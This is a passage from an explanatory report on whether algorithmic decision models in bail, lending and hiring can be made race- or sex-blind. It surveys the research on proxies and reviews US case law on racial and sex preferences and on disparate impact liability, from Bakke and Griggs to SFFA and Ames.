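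A rule that consistently excluded inputs correlated with race would leave designers with almost nothing to use. Yang and Dobbie tested eleven inputs, including age, past convictions, current charge and missed court dates, on data from New York City's courts, and found that every one was correlated with race. Deleting them all would also discard information that distinguishes people of the same race, such as whether a Black defendant has missed five court dates or none.

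In lending, removing inputs from a model can harm the people it is meant to protect. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues that traditional inputs such as income already reflect discrimination in the labour market. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) warns that excluding a broad set of inputs can entrench the existing pattern of lending, because newer kinds of data may identify reliable borrowers whom lenders have overlooked. The fallacy is the belief that regulators can prevent discriminatory results by controlling a model's inputs.

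*Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical mortgage lender that trains a model on 2,000 past customers and sets prices for 2,000 new ones. Gillis concludes that a lender can't rule out the influence of race by excluding it, and that exclusion may even widen the gaps between groups. The exercise uses real loan applications from the Boston area, but the defaults are simulated, partly from lenders' past decisions to reject people, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

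Gillis would instead have regulators test a model's results by comparing the prices it gives to similar borrowers and checking whether a new model widens existing gaps. Gillis (2020), in *Discriminating Credit Algorithms*, leaves the regulator to decide which differences between borrowers may justify a difference in price. The regulator might want only to catch ill intent, or might also want to reduce disparities in credit. Regulators therefore face the same disagreement between anti-classification and anti-subordination when they design the test.

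*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* still focuses on inputs. It proposes a statistical test for each one and argues that this can stop a model from systematically penalising members of protected groups. The test could catch a crude proxy like a postcode. It is less convincing for files with many inputs, because inputs that each pass the test may still reveal a person's group together.

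### Using the characteristic only in training

Computer scientists have also tried to get equal results from a model that isn't told which group a person belongs to. The software uses that information only during training, when it adjusts the model until the groups' selection rates are close. This seems to satisfy both principles, since an employer using the model interviews similar shares of each group without looking at anyone's sex or race.

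In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) used a simulation to show how such a model affects individuals. They simulated 2,000 job applicants and a history of hiring based only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, though women had longer hair on average. Lipton and colleagues then applied a published method for equalising selection rates.

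The method nearly equalised the rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than twelve years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, lost their places because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with too little experience gained places. The model could not favour women directly, so it favoured people who resembled women in the data. This reordered applicants within each sex for a reason unrelated to the job.

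Ordinary inputs can act as proxies for gender, not just inputs like hair length that no employer would knowingly use. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a graduate programme whose model equalises admission rates for men and women by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, a subfield that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning. The policy is meant to help women, but it makes a woman applying in machine learning less likely to be admitted.

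Lipton and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances in the data to rejections. They trained models on half the sample and tested them on the other half. The equalising method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, five of them for women. The harm to women was therefore small, but the method was supposed to help them. Group membership was also hard to guess in this sample, so the method could raise women's selection rate only from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%.

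Setting a separate cutoff for each sex did better, reaching 78.3% with the same accuracy and close to 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy. Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate cutoffs are always at least as accurate, provided the developers know everyone's true chance of success. An employer that has decided how many people to take from each group makes the fewest mistakes by taking those with the highest chances in each, because any other list with the same numbers replaces someone with a less promising member of the same group.

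If the other inputs completely reveal group membership, a sufficiently flexible model can infer each person's group and apply separate cutoffs. It then makes the same decisions as a model that openly uses sex, even though sex is not among its inputs. Lipton and colleagues add that the method gives developers an incentive to collect inputs that reveal group membership, even if these are irrelevant to the job.

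### Using race to remove its influence

Yang and Dobbie draw the opposite lesson from the same problem. They argue that if deleting race shifts its influence onto other inputs, developers have to include race to find out what those inputs predict by themselves. In their design, which they take from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, developers first fit a model with race among the inputs, so that a criminal record gets its own weight of 54.1 points instead of the inflated 70.7. Then, when the model makes predictions, they replace each person's race with the population average.

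In the invented example, everyone with a record then gets a predicted risk of 74% and everyone without one gets 20%. The average is 64% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants. The remaining gap comes from the difference in records, which the method does not correct. If the records differ because police stopped Black people more often, the model still penalises Black defendants for it. Yang and Dobbie therefore offer a second version, which fits the model on white defendants only and applies the resulting weights to everybody. This makes sense if records reflect white defendants' conduct more accurately than Black defendants' conduct.

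They tested both versions on 264,379 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, involving Black and white men whom judges had released before trial. The proxy effects were much smaller than in the example. Being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 2.6 points when the model included race and by 2.8 points when it didn't. For a drunk-driving charge, the figures were 6.4 and 7.2. One reason is that race added only 3.5 points to the risk, compared with 33.0 in the example, so the other variables had less of its influence to pick up when race was left out.

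Yang and Dobbie then simulated the release of the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Drops race | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Sets race to a common value | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Dropping race accounts for most of the change, and removing the proxy effects adds less than one percentage point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that removing them across the whole city would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years and led to only 76 more missed court dates. That matters to those defendants, but an effect this small doesn't support the article's description of proxy effects as substantial, at least for these inputs, and it almost vanished when the simulated court released 90% of defendants.

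Yang and Dobbie's argument from principle doesn't depend on the size of the effect. They hold that anti-classification is about treating individuals the same regardless of race, and that a model can do this only if its developers used race to fit it. US courts would have to accept the use of race in training, which is a separate legal question.

Gillis objects that the method breaks down with machine learning. Yang and Dobbie report that when Gillis used software that selects its own inputs, the software chose race in some random samples of the data but not in others, and gave it varying weights, so there was no stable effect of race to remove. They reply that developers could first subtract from each input the part that race predicts, then train on what is left, though they concede that this needs more research. But developers would need to know a new applicant's race to adjust the applicant's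 file in the same way, and two people of different races with identical files would end up with different inputs.

In a 2018 paper on college admissions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues went further and argued that a college should use race in its predictions, so that test scores and grades can have different weights for different groups. The college would then set a cutoff for each group to get the mix of students it wants. Suppose that test scores predict ability less accurately for Black applicants than for white ones. A blind model then ranks the Black applicants in the wrong order, and a college that uses this ranking to admit more of them will pass over some who are better prepared. With race in the model, it can admit a class that is both more diverse and better prepared. Yang and Dobbie accept the statistical case but doubt that the separate cutoffs are lawful, and *SFFA* has since barred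 US colleges from using this approach.

### When blindness harms the group it should protect

The clearest case is predicting crime, where a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that some places, including Wisconsin, adopted sex-specific tools to avoid this.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge who had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores sentenced him to prison, and Loomis argued that the software's use of sex violated his right to due process. The court rejected the argument, reasoning that including sex made the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the courts. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the decision doesn't settle whether a state may classify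 offenders by sex in this way.

The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, a detail its owner kept secret. Loomis said that the software counted sex as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex. These methods can have opposite effects, so a developer who says only that a tool "takes sex into account" leaves it unclear whom this helps. Counting sex as a risk factor lowers women's scores, but comparing women only with other women can raise them, because a woman whose risk is average for both sexes combined will rank high among women.

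In lending, blindness can harm one disadvantaged group and help another. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They had all the inputs to the platform's risk model but not its scores, so they trained their own blind model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk that women would default and underestimated the risk for Black borrowers. The lender's annual returns fit this pattern. They were 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, and 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups.

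Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors. The researchers estimated that it would also have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points, lowered Black borrowers' approval rate by 3 points, and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model ranked them correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model that included race and sex. A developer who checked only this figure would have missed both errors.

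The study qualifies the older warnings about proxies, because a blind model can use group membership through proxies and still misjudge a group. If the lender's inputs had fully revealed race and sex, the model could have learned each group's risk from them and made neither error, but they revealed too little. The audit covers one lender and relies on the platform's own estimates of borrowers' sex, based on first names, and race, based on surnames and addresses. But the study cites other work that found similar errors in credit scores for both women and Black borrowers.

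### Blind inputs, blind training and blind purpose

Calling a model blind can mean different things. Its inputs are blind if it doesn't receive the characteristic when making a decision. Its training is blind if nobody used the characteristic to fit the model or choose its inputs. Its developers' purpose is blind if they did not choose the design in order to change a group's results. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that machine-learning papers usually define disparate treatment as the use of a protected characteristic, while the key legal question is whether the decision-maker intended to discriminate.

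| Design | Blind inputs | Blind training | Blind purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the characteristic | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the developers chose the other inputs |
| Drop proxies as well | Yes | No, if they use group data to find the proxies | Depends on whether they want to exclude race or change the results |
| Use it only in training | Yes | No | No, if the aim is equal selection rates |
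| Set it to a common value | Yes | No | Yes, if the aim is only to remove its influence |

All four designs have blind inputs, so a supporter of anti-classification who requires only blind inputs has to accept both the employer that rewards long hair to recruit women and the bank in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' example that scores people by postcode to turn away Black borrowers. Requiring a blind purpose excludes both but still allows Yang and Dobbie's method. Requiring blind training as well leaves only the first design, with its proxy effects and its errors about whole groups. This position is consistent, but its supporters can't also claim that race has no influence on the results.

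Anti-subordination gives no reason to value blindness for its own sake. Its supporters would choose whichever design improves a disadvantaged group's position, which in the lending study could mean including sex and leaving out race. They would still have to ask whether underpriced loans help Black borrowers or lead more of them to default.

Either way, developers need data on protected characteristics to find out how a model affects different groups. US law generally bars lenders from collecting this data for loans other than mortgages, so the platform in the lending study had to estimate it. A lender without such data or estimates can show that its model's inputs exclude the protected characteristic, but it can't measure how the model's errors differ between groups.

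## Which preferences for disadvantaged groups have US courts allowed?

A decision-maker with data on group membership can use it openly to favour a disadvantaged group. US courts have ruled on such preferences since the 1970s, and what they allow depends on who is choosing. As of December 2026, governments and bodies that take federal money may favour people by race only in rare cases, chiefly to remedy specific, identified discrimination. Employers have more freedom under Title VII, because two older Supreme Court decisions let them correct a marked imbalance in their workforce without proving that they caused it.

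### Reserved places and set-asides

In *Bakke* (1978), the medical school of the University of California, Davis, reserved 16 of its 100 places each year for members of certain minority groups and considered those applicants separately. The school gave four reasons, and Justice Powell, whose solo opinion decided the case, rejected three. He thought that raising minority numbers for their own sake was simply discrimination, and he found almost no evidence that the programme would bring doctors to neglected areas. He also refused to let the school make up for "societal discrimination", meaning the general effects of prejudice rather than a wrong by anyone in particular, because such an injury "may be ageless in its reach into the past". He accepted the fourth reason, the educational benefits of a diverse student body. But he held that a university could pursue those benefits only by counting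 race as a "plus" in an individual's file, so the reserved places were unlawful.

In the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (*SFFA*), Roberts traced the modern law back to this opinion. Four other Justices in *Bakke* would have let governments remedy the effects of societal discrimination, which is the anti-subordination argument for preferences, but they were one vote short of a majority.

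In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), a majority of the Supreme Court first applied strict scrutiny to preferences by state and local governments. Richmond, Virginia, required its main building contractors to pass at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The city called this a remedy for discrimination in construction, since half its residents were Black but minority firms had won only 0.67% of its main contracts over five years. The Court found the comparison uninformative because most residents don't run building firms. The city needed to know how many qualified minority firms existed and how much work they got. The city had also included Eskimos and Aleuts in the program with no evidence that anyone in Richmond had discriminated against them, and it hadn't considered helping small firms of every race. Under *Croson*, a city could still act if it had proof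 that local contractors were shutting out minority firms, even if the city's only role had been to pay those contractors.

*Adarand v. Peña* (1995) extended strict scrutiny to the federal government. The government paid highway contractors extra for hiring firms run by disadvantaged people, and it presumed that members of certain minorities were disadvantaged. A white-owned firm made the lowest bid for a guardrail job but lost it. The Court told the lower courts to apply the stricter test, without deciding whether the programme was lawful. Justice O'Connor added that some programmes could pass the test.

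### Why twenty points failed and a "plus" did not

On the same day in 2003, the Court decided two cases about the University of Michigan. Its undergraduate college and law school both favoured Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants and gave diversity as the reason. The Court accepted that reason in both cases but upheld only the law school's method.

The undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150, and 100 points guaranteed admission. According to the opinions in FindLaw's *Gratz v. Bollinger*, academic performance could earn up to 110 points, living in Michigan earned 10, leadership up to 5 and an outstanding essay up to 3. Members of the favoured minorities automatically received 20. The college awarded these 20 points without considering what a particular minority applicant would bring, and it admitted almost every qualified one. The majority observed that an applicant with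 Picasso's talent would get at most five points for it.

The law school had staff read every file and gave race no fixed weight, but race still mattered a great deal. According to the evidence in FindLaw's *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the school admitted 35% of its minority applicants in 2000, and its own expert estimated that it would have admitted 10% if it had ignored race. Minority students' share of the class would have fallen from 14.5% to 4%. The law school's system and the college's points system therefore differed more in method than in the size of the preference. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Gratz*, preferred the college's open points system to getting similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises".

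A scoring model works like the college's worksheet, because it applies one formula to every file. Separate cutoffs are fixed points in another form. If s is an applicant's score before the bonus, the college admitted a minority applicant when

s + 20 ≥ 100, which is the same as s ≥ 80.

An employer that sets group B's cutoff 20 points lower than group A's therefore does what the college did. A more complex model could weigh group membership differently for each applicant, as a human reader might, but the Court never said whether a formula could provide the individual consideration that *Grutter* required.

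The college also argued that it received too many applications to read each one as the law school did. The Court replied that administrative difficulty doesn't make an unconstitutional system lawful. Public bodies that build models because they can't read every application would get the same answer. Human review didn't make the system lawful either. O'Connor, who wrote the opinion upholding the law school's method, called the college's review committee "a kind of afterthought". Staff could flag files for the committee only after adding the points, and the university couldn't show how many files it saw.

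### The end of the diversity justification

In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Court struck down two school districts' integration plans by five votes to four. Seattle used race as a tie-breaker for places at popular high schools, and Louisville kept Black enrolment at most schools between 15% and 50%. Seattle had never segregated its schools by law, and a judge had already released Louisville from its desegregation order, so neither district had a proven wrong left to remedy. The plans also used crude categories, such as white and non-white, and changed few pupils' assignments, which made it hard to argue that they were necessary.

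Kennedy cast the fifth vote but wrote separately. He would have let districts consider racial effects when they choose school sites, draw attendance zones and recruit, because none of these steps assigns a pupil to a school by race. Comparing whole models by their effects on groups looks more like drawing a zone than assigning a pupil. But Kennedy was only one justice, and he has since left the Court.

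Harvard and the University of North Carolina both believed they were following *Grutter*. Harvard's application readers could consider race in an applicant's overall rating. At the last stage, its committee trimmed the class using a list that gave four facts about each applicant: family ties to Harvard, athletic recruitment, eligibility for financial aid and race. North Carolina's readers could give a plus for race. The universities said they sought diversity to train future leaders, produce new knowledge and break down stereotypes.

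In *SFFA*, the Supreme Court found these aims too vague for a judge to measure. The racial categories didn't fit the aims either, since "Asian" covered both South and East Asians, and North Carolina's lawyer couldn't say how the university classified applicants from the Middle East. Race also counted against some applicants, because places were limited. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. The majority also objected to the assumption that people of one race think alike and to the lack of an end date. In *Grutter*, the Court had expected preferences to become unnecessary within 25 years. Neither university planned to stop, and the Court held that regular reviews could not substitute for an end date.

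These demands leave very little room for racial preferences. A university that names no target gives judges nothing to measure, but if it aims for a certain share of each race, it is engaged in "racial balancing", which the Court calls patently unconstitutional. A state agency that set separate cutoffs by race to equalize selection rates would have a measurable aim, but it could face the same charge. Most of the Court's examples of measurable aims were remedies such as back pay, where a judge can work out whether the payment has made up for what a worker lost.

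*SFFA* still lets universities consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, as long as the university credits a quality of character or an ability that the individual shows. A program that added points whenever an essay mentioned race would fail this condition. The decision left open whether military academies may use race in admissions. It covers private universities that take federal money, because nobody in the case disputed that Title VI holds them to the constitutional rule.

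### What counts as a remedy

The Supreme Court said in 2023 that, outside university admissions, it had accepted only two reasons for a government to act on the basis of race. One is to prevent imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The other is to remedy "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute".

In *United States v. Paradise* (1987), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a promotion quota for Alabama's state police. The force had not employed a single Black trooper in nearly four decades, and after a court ordered it to hire some, it went years without promoting them to higher ranks. A judge then required it to promote one Black trooper for every white one, as long as qualified candidates were available, until it had a fair promotion procedure. The quota was far more rigid than anything Harvard did, but it remedied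 a proven violation by the same employer and had a clear end.

Without a court order, a government needs a strong basis in evidence before it adopts a preference. Statistics can supply part of that evidence if they compare the people chosen with those qualified to be chosen, which Richmond's didn't. The preference must also be temporary and no broader than the discrimination it is meant to remedy.

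Suppose a city screens job applicants with a model, and an audit shows that few people from group B reach the interview. That disparity doesn't establish a violation. To justify a preference for group B, the city would need evidence that its own hiring, or an industry it paid, had unlawfully excluded the group. Remedying such exclusion is the one exception that supporters of anti-classification usually allow. Banks and colleagues read *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision, as also pointing towards permitting attention to race only to counter intentional discrimination.

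### Voluntary plans under Title VII

The Court treated private employers differently in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). At a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana, fewer than 2% of the skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local labour force. The company and the union set up a training programme and reserved half its places for Black employees until the two shares were about equal. Brian Weber, a white worker who lost a place to Black colleagues with less seniority, argued that Title VII prohibited this preference.

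Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had left private employers free to take such steps voluntarily to end "manifest racial imbalances in traditionally segregated job categories". The opinion found that the Kaiser plan didn't unnecessarily harm white workers' interests, because nobody lost a job because of it and half the training places remained open to them. The plan was also temporary and would end when the imbalance did.

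In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court applied these conditions to sex. Santa Clara County's transport agency in California had 238 skilled craft workers, none of them women, although women made up 36.4% of the county's labour force. Seven candidates for a road dispatcher's job passed the interview. Paul Johnson scored 75 and Diane Joyce 73, and the agency chose Joyce, counting her sex as one factor. The Court upheld the choice by six votes to three. It held that an employer doesn't have to point to its own past discrimination. This is the main difference from the constitutional rule, which Johnson hadn't raised.

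*Johnson* also limits how an employer may use numbers. For jobs that need special training, the Supreme Court required employers to compare their workforce with the people in the area who have that training. *Croson* required a similar comparison two years later. The Court warned in *Johnson* that a plan which ignored differences in qualifications would dictate "mere blind hiring by the numbers". It upheld the agency's plan because the plan told managers to weigh many factors and set no places aside for women. The plan had no end date, but its purpose was to reach a balanced workforce, not to maintain one by preference.

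Under these cases, the screening employer could defend a modest preference for group B among well-qualified applicants if the group had traditionally been excluded from skilled jobs in the employer's region. Raising every group B score by a fixed amount until the numbers matched would look much more like blind hiring. In 1991, Congress separately banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

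### Do *Weber* and *Johnson* still bind?

*Weber*'s weak point has always been the wording of Title VII. In *Johnson*, Justice O'Connor voted for the agency and accepted *Weber* as precedent, but she conceded that the Court had interpreted the statute "to permit what its language read literally would prohibit". The present Court gives more weight to literal wording.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) shows how the Supreme Court now reads Title VII. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for a gay woman, then demoted her and replaced her with a gay man. Some appeals courts required majority-group plaintiffs to offer extra evidence of "background circumstances", meaning signs that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. All nine Justices rejected that requirement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department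 of Youth Services*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson explained that the test for discrimination is the same whichever group the plaintiff belongs to, Amy Howe reports. The old rule had applied in 20 states and the District of Columbia, according to CBS News.

*Ames* was about what a plaintiff must prove and did not address voluntary plans. It makes it easier for a group A applicant to sue over a preference for group B, and the Court's emphasis on the statute protecting every individual equally gives such applicants an argument against *Weber*. But an employer can still cite a valid plan as its defense.

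Employers who justify a preference by diversity alone are in a weaker position. In 1996 the federal appeals court for New Jersey and Pennsylvania held that a school board had violated Title VII when it dismissed a white teacher instead of an equally senior Black one to keep a department diverse. The board had no past discrimination or racial imbalance to correct. Judge Bove (2026), in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, wrote for the same court that the "naked invocation of a diversity preference" is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

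When Bergenfield, New Jersey, had to choose a police chief in 2019, it passed over Christopher Massey, its white deputy chief, for Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain. One council member testified that Rabboh would make a better chief partly because "he's a minority", and Massey testified that the borough's administrator had called the decision "all about race". The court held that Massey was entitled to a trial, but it did not find that the borough had discriminated. Jurors might still decide that the officials' talk of diversity was innocent. Massey sued under New Jersey law and the Constitution, not Title VII, but the court interpreted the state law in line with *Ames*.

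The borough also tried to justify its decision on remedial grounds, and Bove explained why they failed. Its lawyers cited agreements that had settled an earlier discrimination suit by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The later agreement required the borough to advertise police exams to Black residents but did not require it to prefer anyone for chief, and nothing showed that the council had considered either agreement when it voted. The borough's equal opportunity policy did not identify an imbalance or give a basis for finding one, and it set no goal or standards for reaching one. An employer that adjusts a model and looks for a justification only after someone sues would have the same difficulty.

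*Weber* and *Johnson* still bind lower courts. Only the Supreme Court can overrule them, and it did not do so in *SFFA*, which interpreted the Constitution and Title VI, or in *Ames*. In March 2026, Bove's opinion repeated the rule that a valid affirmative action plan is not discriminatory. But an employer that adopts such a plan now risks a lawsuit in which the Supreme Court reconsiders *Weber* and *Johnson*.

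### Preferences in private contracts

Businesses that give grants or choose suppliers are subject to another statute, Section 1981, which began as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The Supreme Court held in 1976 that it protects white people too.

The Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that gave $20,000 grants to small businesses owned by Black women, who receive well under 1% of venture capital. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group led by Edward Blum, who founded the organisation that sued Harvard, challenged the contest under Section 1981. In June 2024 a federal appeals court voted two to one to order the fund to suspend the contest. The fund had argued that the First Amendment protected its grants because they expressed support for Black women. The majority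 replied that the right to express an opinion doesn't include a right to refuse to contract with people because of their race.

It also held that the contest couldn't qualify as a remedial plan of the kind *Weber* allowed, because it excluded everyone except Black women. The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that the contest was probably unlawful. The parties settled that September, when the fund agreed to close the contest. The opinion remains binding on federal trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The court did not decide whether a grant-maker could count race as one factor in a remedial plan. Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, so it would not have prevented a contest for women of all races.

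### Preferences for women

Courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to governments' sex-based preferences, a rule that Justice Neil Gorsuch restated in *SFFA*, as Banks and colleagues note. A government that prefers women therefore needn't prove that no other means would work.

In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the Court upheld a pension formula that let women leave out more of their low-earning years than men, because it compensated them for discrimination at work. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), it rejected the same defence for a nursing school that admitted only women, because women already earned more than nine in ten nursing degrees and so had no disadvantage in that field to overcome. The government therefore still needs evidence of the disadvantage it claims to remedy. In 2021 a federal appeals court stopped a pandemic relief fund from giving priority to women-owned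 restaurants, because the government hadn't shown discrimination against women in that industry.

A public agency could defend a sex-conscious risk score or selection model more easily than a race-conscious one. The lighter constitutional test for sex classifications doesn't help private employers, because Title VII treats sex and race preferences alike, and *Weber* and *Johnson* set the conditions for both.

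### The dissenters' reading of the same cases

Banks and colleagues describe *Bakke*, *Croson* and *Adarand* as steps by which the Court gave up the distinction between racial classifications that maintain a hierarchy and those that dismantle one. Dissenting justices kept it. In *Croson*, Thurgood Marshall objected that Richmond, the former capital of the Confederacy, was trying to undo exclusion it knew at first hand. In *Parents Involved*, Stephen Breyer argued that using race to bring children together differs from using it to keep them apart. Accepting the distinction doesn't mean approving every preference. In *Gratz*, Breyer agreed with Ginsburg that officials may treat policies of inclusion differently from policies of exclusion, but he voted against the college's points system.

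Sonia Sotomayor made the historical argument most fully in *SFFA*. The Congress that wrote the Fourteenth Amendment rejected wording that would have barred states from recognising any distinction of colour. It also funded the Freedmen's Bureau, which helped people freed from slavery and spent $407,752 on Black colleges between 1867 and 1870, compared with $3,000 on white ones. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the bill extending the Bureau because it favoured one class of citizens, and Congress overrode him. Sotomayor also cited the words "white citizens" in the 1866 Act, later the basis of the suit against the Fearless Fund, as proof that its drafters were not colorblind. She read *Brown* as a race-conscious decision because it ordered white schools to admit Black children to end a caste system.

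Roberts answered mainly with precedent. He wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly refused to accept societal discrimination as a justification, and that the dissents didn't even cite *Croson*. He added that neither university had defended its programme as a remedy for its own past exclusion of Black students. His answer describes the state of the law well, but it doesn't address what the amendment's drafters believed.

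Thomas argued that the Bureau helped people because they had been enslaved, not because of their race. That explains much of its work, but it is less convincing for the money Congress set aside in 1866 for "destitute colored women and children", whether or not they had been slaves. These were federal laws and the Equal Protection Clause restricts the states, but since *Adarand* the Court has held Congress to the same rule. Under that doctrine, programmes that the amendment's authors enacted would now face strict scrutiny.

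## Must US decision-makers still answer for unequal results?

As of December 2026, an employer that gives nobody a preference can still break federal law, under Title VII, if its hiring model screens out one group without good reason. This is called disparate impact. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule, and its lawyers argue that the version in force for decades is unconstitutional. But workers can still sue, and several states have similar rules.

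### From a power plant to the 1991 Act

Until 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White workers hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

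In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Duke Power, although the lower courts had found that the company hadn't meant to discriminate. It lost because it hadn't shown that its diploma and test requirements were related to the work. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at employers' motives.

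In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a more conservative Court narrowed the rule. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most packing-line workers were non-white and most workers in the better jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast proved nothing by itself, since it didn't show how many qualified non-white people had wanted the better jobs. The Court also required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and to persuade a court that the employer's justification was inadequate. The employer only had to offer some evidence for its justification.

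Congress replied with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The Act made employers prove their justification but still required workers to identify a specific practice. As an exception, a worker may challenge a whole selection process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This exception suits machine learning, because nobody can say which of several hundred inputs led to an applicant's rejection.

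### The three steps of a lawsuit

If an applicant from group B sues over the screening model, the applicant must first prove that it causes a disparate impact on group B. The employer must then prove that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

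An employer can't answer the first step by pointing to a balanced final list. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave a written promotion exam that 80% of white candidates and 54% of Black candidates passed. It then chose among those who passed so that, overall, a larger share of Black candidates than white candidates was promoted. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the exam sue, because Title VII protects individuals, not only the group as a whole. A screening model is usually an early stage like that exam, so an employer can't defend the model's unequal results by evening out the numbers at the interview.

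At the second step, the employer's main evidence will be the model's accuracy. Banks and colleagues expect that reliance on accuracy to strain the doctrine, because accuracy and equal results can conflict. They add that the doctrine gives courts little guidance on which gap between groups matters most when a model can't close them all. Courts have usually looked at selection rates.

A worker who wins a disparate impact suit can receive back pay and an order to change the practice, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. These suits are therefore less attractive to private lawyers, which makes the government's role as a plaintiff more important.

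### The four-fifths rule and the Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to tell employers how to judge their own tests. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. The screening model with equal error rates failed this rule, with a ratio of 0.76 against the threshold of 0.8.

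An employer that passes the four-fifths rule can still face action, because the guidelines allow agencies to act on smaller differences that are significant in both statistical and practical terms. Agencies can also disregard larger differences based on very few people. If an employer selects five of ten applicants from group A and three of ten from group B, the ratio is only 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. If it screens 100,000 applicants from each group and selects 50% of one and 49% of the other, the ratio is 0.98, yet chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries. Models that screen huge numbers of people will often produce small but statistically significant differences like this, and the four-fifths rule can't determine whether they matter in practice.

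Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must validate it. The employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job needs. The guidelines call 34 items of documentation essential for the first kind of study alone. Courts have often given the guidelines weight, but the guidelines are the agencies' interpretation of Title VII and don't have the force of the statute.

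### Why the Constitution has no such rule

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to make the *Griggs* rule a constitutional requirement. The case concerned a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, DC, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, worried that a constitutional rule against unequal effects would threaten a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more heavily, and therefore the average Black person.

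Title VII also covers public employers, so applicants can still challenge a police exam for its unequal results. People whom a government model judges in some other role, such as defendants given a risk score or families applying for benefits, have no general federal law like Title VII to rely on. Title VI covers agencies that take federal money, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court held that individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI regulations on unequal effects, which left enforcement to the government.

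In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court allowed disparate impact claims under another statute, the Fair Housing Act, but set limits on them. A Dallas group had complained that Texas awarded tax credits for low-income housing mostly in minority neighbourhoods. Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, required "robust causality", meaning that a plaintiff has to tie the disparity to a particular policy. Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interests their policies serve. Without such safeguards, he wrote, defendants might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The Dallas group lost when the case went back to the trial court.

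Kennedy also wrote that the doctrine serves to catch unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility, which are hard to prove. He added that housing authorities may pursue integration by race-neutral means, and that being aware of race while doing so doesn't make a plan unlawful. Both sides of the present dispute therefore rely on his opinion.

### What the Court decided about voting in 2026

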